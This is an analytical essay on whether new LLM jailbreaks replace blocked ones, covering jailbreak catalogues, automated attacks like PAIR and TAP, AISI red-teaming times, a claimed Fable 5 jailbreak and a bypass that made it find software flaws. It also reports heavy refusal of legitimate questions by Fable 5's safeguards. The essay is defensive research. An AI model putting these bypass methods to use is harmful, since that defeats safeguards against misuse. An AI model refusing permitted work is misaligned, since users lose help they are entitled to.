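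Attackers wait for an old exploit to fail because a new one takes a lot of work to make. Jailbreaks can take much less work, since Shen and colleagues got some prompts working again by changing one word in ten. How widely a defence is used may therefore matter less for jailbreaks than for exploits, except when the defence takes a long search to beat.

### Why ageing detectors say little about scale

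Malware detectors become less accurate as they age, which people often take as a sign that attackers are adapting to them. In *McNdroid*, Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on Android apps from 2013 and tested them on later apps, using a collection of 858,859 apps that runs to 2025. They rated the detectors by F1 score, which combines the share of malware a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. One typical detector scored 92 out of 100 on apps from 2014, 40 on apps from 2016 and 2017, and 36 on apps from 2018 to 2025.

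*LAMDA* (2025), which describes a similar collection, attributes ageing to changes in developers' habits, in Android itself and in malware authors' strategies, and names the last as the most important. Kamol and colleagues' results make that doubtful, because harmless apps had changed more since 2013 than malicious ones. On apps from 2018 onwards, the same detector would still have rated a randomly chosen malicious app as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one 84% of the time. No attacker had faced these detectors, or the jailbreak detector that Piet and colleagues built.

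### A larger prize, more people and more feedback

When a system becomes popular, attackers have more to gain from breaking it, more people try, and more information circulates about what works. Each of these changes can lead to new attacks, but none is itself selection.

A larger prize makes it worth putting more effort into an attack, even if nobody copies it. It can also make attackers stop evading a defence. Analysts often study malware inside virtual machines, which are simulated computers, so attackers began writing malware that checks for virtual machines and hides its behaviour there. Maffia, Nisi and colleagues (2021), in *Longitudinal Study of the Prevalence of Malware Evasive Techniques*, found that the share of Windows malware using at least one evasive technique rose from 32% in 2016 to 40% in 2020, while checks for virtual machines became less common. One of these checks was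 the most popular technique in 2016 and 2017 but had dropped out of the top 20 by 2020. Maffia and colleagues suggest that companies had begun to run their own servers on virtual machines, so malware that hid on virtual machines was missing valuable victims.

When more people try to jailbreak a model, they produce more variants, just as more infections give a pathogen more chances to mutate. If each person has a one in 10,000 chance of finding a jailbreak, the chance that at least one of 1,000 people finds it is about 10%. With 100,000 people, it is almost certain that someone will. Selection then has more variants to act on, but somebody would find the jailbreak even if no one ever shared it.

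More feedback helps attackers improve their attacks, which is design rather than selection. Attackers can sometimes get that feedback even if a defence isn't widely used. For example, a spammer could download SpamAssassin and test messages against it in private. Heavy use of an AI system also gives its developer more attacks to learn from, so attackers may not gain on balance.

Selection begins only when people copy the jailbreaks that work, but wide use of a defence can then make selection much stronger. Suppose people try jailbreaks on systems chosen at random. If 20% of systems block an old jailbreak, it works 80% of the time, and a variant that works on every system succeeds only 1.25 times as often. If 80% of systems block the old jailbreak, the variant succeeds five times as often.

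A company could measure the effect of wide use by giving the same classifier to different shares of users in several language communities that seldom exchange prompts. If wide use matters, new jailbreaks should replace the blocked ones faster where more users have the classifier. The company would have to leave some users without the classifier for a while, which would be hard to justify for dangerous material but might be acceptable for something harmless, such as crossword answers.

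### What jailbreakers want

Someone who spreads malware gains from every victim, so the number of users matters directly. But someone who jailbreaks a chatbot for their own use gets the same answer whether the chatbot has a thousand other users or a billion, so the share of users drops out of the formula. In the earlier example, the jailbreaker has a 10% chance on the popular system and a 50% chance on the smaller one, and should choose the popular one only if its help is worth more than five times as much. It may well be for a task that only the most capable model can do. The attacker then chooses the model for its ability, and would have the same reason to look for an escape if hardly anyone else used it.

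A model's popularity matters more to people who sell or post jailbreaks, because its users are their potential customers or readers. It also matters to people who write prompt injections, because the users are their victims. The precedents from malware and spam therefore probably apply better to prompt injections than to jailbreaks.

Hobbyists and researchers often seek recognition, which Allodi and colleagues count as a kind of revenue. For them a stronger defence can be a better target. If beating a defence that blocks 99% of attacks earns 100 times as much admiration as beating one that blocks half, the average payoff per attack is 1 against the stronger defence and 0.5 against the weaker one. This would help explain why researchers kept breaking image defences that almost nobody used. With a bounty, the developer sets the prize and can offer it for a model that has few users or hasn't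 been released. The winner also reports the jailbreak to the developer, so a bounty can draw a lot of effort to a model without adding to the jailbreaks in circulation.

There is little recent evidence on whether attackers' effort follows a model's popularity. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, examined 97,895 threads from cybercrime forums that mentioned AI-related terms between November 2022 and December 2025, and later extended the sample to July 2026. Most of the criminals who used AI chose mainstream products over tools made for crime. We would expect this if popularity attracts attackers, but the popular models are also among the most capable, and criminals may be using what they already know.

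Hughes and colleagues also think people have exaggerated the role of jailbroken models in teaching people to hack. Beginners on the forums valued the company of other hackers as much as the knowledge, and unskilled users got more out of ready-made scripts than out of AI coding tools. So a successful jailbreak may be of little use to many would-be criminals.

Nobody appears to have published a comparison between the number of jailbreak attempts on each model and the number of people who use it, though companies could make one from their logs. If popular models receive more attempts only because more people use them, attempts per thousand conversations should be about the same for popular and unpopular models with similar abilities and safeguards. A higher rate on the popular models would suggest that attackers seek them out.

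## Whether new jailbreaks replace the ones that stop working

When a defence stops a jailbreak, its users may find another jailbreak, switch to a weaker model or give up. Only finding another jailbreak counts as replacement. Researchers in France tracked both how many children carried pneumococci and how many fell seriously ill. An equivalent record for jailbreaks would count all successful jailbreaks, old and new, and measure the harm they did.

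Suppose people jailbreak a chatbot 100 times a day, 90 times with well-known prompts and 10 times with others. A new safeguard cuts the 90 to 10. If successes with other prompts rise to 90, replacement is complete. If they rise to 40, it is partial, and if they stay at 10, there is none. Even then, the other prompts' share of all successes rises from 10% to 50%, because successes with well-known prompts have fallen. A growing share of unfamiliar jailbreaks doesn't by itself show replacement.

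No developer appears to have published a count of the new jailbreaks that replace the ones that stop working. Researchers have measured how many old jailbreaks stop working and how long experts take to find new ones.

### How quickly old jailbreaks stop working

0DIN, a company that pays researchers for the jailbreaks they report, runs its catalogue of known jailbreaks against each new model. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports how many worked on three successive Anthropic models: 130 on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5.

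The 11 is a minimum, because Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 three days after launch, which cut 0DIN's testing short. If 0DIN had got through only half its catalogue by then, the full figure would be about 22, still less than a quarter of the figure for Opus 4.8. Hall does not explain what counted as a working jailbreak or what the jailbreaks obtained. 0DIN also sells a scanner that tests models against known attacks, so it has a commercial reason to stress that old jailbreaks still work on new models.

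A more basic problem is that a jailbreak enters the catalogue because it worked on some model, so its success rate has more room to fall than to rise. Suppose 100 jailbreaks work on a model. Each new model blocks 70% of those that worked on the last one, and attackers then find 70 replacements. Attackers always end up with 100 working jailbreaks, but someone who kept testing only the original 100 would find 30 that work on the second model and 9 on the third.

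0DIN's catalogue grows as researchers report more jailbreaks, which reduces this bias. In the example, the count would stay at 30 at each launch if the catalogue included every replacement. The drop to 11 therefore probably reflects a better defence, at least in part. But Hall does not say how large the catalogue was at each test or how many of its entries were recent. A test on launch day also can't include the jailbreaks that people later develop for the new model, so it can't detect replacement.

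Repeated tests of the same attacks give better evidence that updates cause the decline. Chu, Liu and colleagues (*JailbreakRadar*, 2025) tried 12 attacks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 every two weeks from January to August 2024. On 16 February, OpenAI moved GPT-3.5 to a new version. All but one of the attacks then became less successful on it, and the update largely stopped the prompts taken from the internet. GPT-4 stayed on the same version throughout, and only two attacks became slightly less successful on it. If age alone had weakened the attacks, they should have become less successful on both models.

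PAIR and TAP, two of the methods that held up fairly well on GPT-3.5, use a language model to write a new prompt for each question instead of starting from an existing jailbreak. The model then revises the prompt based on the results. Blocking one of these prompts does little to stop either method, because both methods write new ones.

Chu and colleagues also tested what happened when they added eight defences at once to nine language models.

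| Attack | Starts from a known jailbreak | Success without added defences | Success with all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAA | Yes | 87% | 0% |
| AutoDAN | Yes | 70% | 0% |
| TAP | No | 65% | 19% |
| PAIR | No | 64% | 16% |
| DrAttack | No | 63% | 36% |

Attacks that start from a known jailbreak produce prompts that resemble it, so the defences could recognise them. LAA had been the most successful attack and fell to zero, which left DrAttack in first place. But DrAttack now succeeded less than half as often as LAA had before. For someone who always picks the best available attack, replacement was partial. (All these rates are high partly because the models answered 42% of the questions without any jailbreak or added defence.)

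In July 2026, FAR.AI tested models by combining known techniques in new ways and found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates that an attacker using the same tools would probably need to spend more than $14,000 to find one. For Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to develop an attack that worked in every field tested, and $24 was enough for cyber misuse alone. In August, F5's *Capability Is Closing the Open-Closed Gap. Security Is Not* (2026) also ranked Fable 5 first for security and Grok 4.5 last, though F5 sells security products.

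Combining known jailbreak techniques is rather like capsule switching in pneumococci, since both make new variants from existing parts. It broke Grok but not the best-defended models. An attacker with more expertise could do better, because expert knowledge increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold on some models, and FAR.AI deliberately left some known attacks out of the test.

### How long a new jailbreak takes to find

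The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) looks for jailbreaks that work on each new model, which comes closer to measuring replacement. According to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. But the expert time needed to find one for biological misuse increased about 40-fold between two models released six months apart.

Davies reports that breaking the first model took about ten minutes and breaking the second took over seven hours. The team broke the first model with a public attack it already knew, so the 40-fold increase compares the time needed to use an old jailbreak with the time needed to find a new one for a better-defended model. The replacement worked about as well on the second model as the old jailbreak had on the first.

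Davies calls time a "pretty rough" measure. His team was gaining experience, so researchers with the same skills as before might have needed even longer for the second model. But the comparison covers only two models and one of the most heavily defended kinds of misuse. The team needed about 30 minutes for some of the latest models from different developers and about five hours for others. AISI also warns that getting a model to answer doesn't show whether the answer is accurate or whether a novice could use it.

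Davies attributes the improvement to developers' investment in safeguards, because more capable models were only slightly harder to jailbreak. In a competition that AISI ran with Grey Swan AI, differences in capability accounted for about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack (R² = 0.097). A developer that spends little on safeguards therefore can't expect old jailbreaks to stop working just because its next model is more capable.

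If the time had kept growing 40-fold every six months, the next model would have taken about 280 hours. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports a much lower, more recent figure: AISI developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours, although this was for cyber misuse and so isn't directly comparable. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request in the test, including those that required the model to act as an agent over several steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

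OpenAI put much more effort into defending its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) states that the model's cyber safeguards block about ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models. The company also used over 700,000 hours of processor time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. Without its outer safeguards, the model resisted jailbreaks only about as well as its recent predecessors, so most of the improvement probably came from the classifiers and other systems around it.

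AISI still found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before the launch of GPT-5.6, some of them within hours. The security site Penligent, which summarises this part of the system card, adds that the jailbreaks seemed to leave the model's hacking ability intact. OpenAI reproduced and blocked the reported attacks, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

This is strong evidence that experts can find replacements, and they did so before the public had access to the model. It also fits with FAR.AI's failure to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol in July. By then OpenAI had blocked the attacks from the earlier tests. FAR.AI was also combining known techniques, whereas AISI's experts could design attacks for the specific model they were testing.

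The hours an expert needs to find a jailbreak may become a worse measure of difficulty as attackers automate the search. In February 2026 AISI announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the automated method that later got past Anthropic's deployed classifiers in tests by Zhu and colleagues. Once someone has built such a tool, finding another jailbreak may take a lot of computing but little expert time.

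### Fable 5's launch, suspension and return

Before Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, AISI, the US government, outside companies and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking the model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, none of them found a universal jailbreak. AISI had previously succeeded against every system it tested, but Anthropic doesn't say how many of the hours were AISI's.

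Soon after the launch, someone known online as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have "liberated" Fable 5 and posted screenshots of answers on subjects including hacking, chemistry and explosives. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that, according to the company, some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and the others contained only general information that was already public. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which may have written the answers that did not come from Fable 5.

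Anthropic also argued that Pliny had overcome the model's own refusals but not the separate classifiers that guard against the most dangerous uses. If so, Pliny's method counts as a new jailbreak in a catalogue that includes any way of getting past a refusal, but not in one limited to methods that obtain help with the most dangerous uses.

On 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Hall blames Pliny's jailbreak for the suspension. Anthropic attributes it to the Amazon researchers' report of a different method, which made Fable 5 identify software flaws. Anthropic is the more reliable source here, since it reviewed the report with the government and Amazon.

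Critics of the ban thought the bypass was harmless. Willison (2026), in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, quotes the security researcher Kate Moussouris, who says Fable 5 refused to review code for security problems but would fix it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its work into scripts for testing the repairs. Moussouris argues that defenders do this every day and that removing the ability would make a model worse at fixing bugs.

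Anthropic had also judged the bypass almost useless to attackers, and it argued that banning every model with a narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases. Officials may have feared that the method would also work for more dangerous tasks. But Anthropic said that the directive did not give details of the concern, and that nobody had shown the company a jailbreak that led to a harmful result.

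The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with the new classifier against Amazon's technique. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic says the center agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The classifier raises more false alarms on harmless coding requests, which partly confirms Moussouris's warning.

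The case is good evidence that a known technique stopped working, but it provides little evidence about what people did next. FAR.AI's July tests don't settle whether people found a replacement, because they counted only universal jailbreaks. Amazon's method worked for one kind of task, so the tests would not have counted an equally narrow replacement.

### Blocking harmless requests to leave a margin

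Blocking some probably harmless requests, as Anthropic does, can make new jailbreaks less dangerous even if it can't prevent them. Suppose a classifier gives every request a danger score from 0 to 100, and harmful requests score at least 80. If it blocks everything from 80 upwards, a harmful request that would have scored 85 can get through with a disguise that lowers its score by 10 points. If it blocks everything from 50 upwards, the same disguise works only for requests that would have scored between 50 and 59, none of which are harmful. Anthropic calls a range like the one from 50 to 80 a "safety margin".

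Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four categories, and the margin falls mostly in the third.

| Category | Example | What the classifier should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk, with legitimate uses | Developing an exploit for a security test | Block until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
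| Low-risk, with legitimate uses | Finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
| Harmless | Debugging | Allow |

On 30 June, Anthropic considered every jailbreak reported so far for Fable 5 to be minor, reaching the margin or sometimes the ambiguous requests beyond it. If so, new jailbreaks could replace old ones in number but do much less harm, as happened with the pneumococcal serotypes in France.

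The company's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale is meant to account for this difference. It has five levels, from CJS-0 to CJS-4. A jailbreak that takes attackers no further than their existing tools gets CJS-0, however easy it is to find or use. For the rest, the total score on the four criteria sets a provisional level. Assessors may raise that level, for example if no fix is likely soon, but may not lower it.

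Each CJS level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If "several" means five, one CJS-3 jailbreak is as serious as 25 at CJS-1. If ten CJS-1 jailbreaks then replaced one at CJS-3, the number of jailbreaks would rise tenfold while the total danger fell by 60%. But Anthropic benefits from a standard that rates cases like the Amazon bypass low, and it published the scale soon after arguing that the bypass was trivial. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are among the partners helping to develop the framework, which may limit that bias.

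Some users find the margin a considerable inconvenience, while others hardly notice it. Tech Jacks Solutions cites an early Anthropic figure that Fable 5 handed over to Opus 4.8 in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. But *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, Fable 5's score fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when refusals counted as wrong answers. This suggests it refused about two-fifths of the questions, assuming it would have done as well on those as on the rest.

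On another test, Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, and the pass rate was 17.6% on those its safeguards handed to Opus 4.8. The combined rate of 22.0% implies that the safeguards handed over about 15% of tasks. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, Fable's filters are almost certainly stricter than those of any other leading model.

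Developers can reduce these drawbacks by narrowing the margin, as Anthropic later did for biology. But unless they also make the classifier more accurate, a smaller disguise will get a harmful request through. In the example, moving the threshold from 50 to 75 would let the 10-point disguise work on harmful requests that scored between 80 and 84. Some old jailbreaks could then work again unchanged.

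### Partial replacement at a higher cost

New jailbreaks seem to have almost fully replaced the old ones for experts, who can still find one for most models, but much less so for ordinary users seeking dangerous help. Someone who used to copy a public prompt in a few minutes may now need hours of expert work or a sophisticated automated search. Most people can't do either, so they depend on someone else to share a working jailbreak, which the developer may block soon afterwards.

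The record therefore suggests that new jailbreaks have partly replaced the ones that stopped working, at least for the most dangerous requests on the best-defended models. Many old jailbreaks still work on weaker models and for requests that developers guard less heavily, so attackers don't yet need replacements there.

It is too early to say whether the gain will last. Fable 5 is the most promising case, because thousands of hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak by the time it returned. But the model had been public for only three days before the suspension, so outsiders had little time to look for one. Anthropic thinks somebody will probably find a universal jailbreak.
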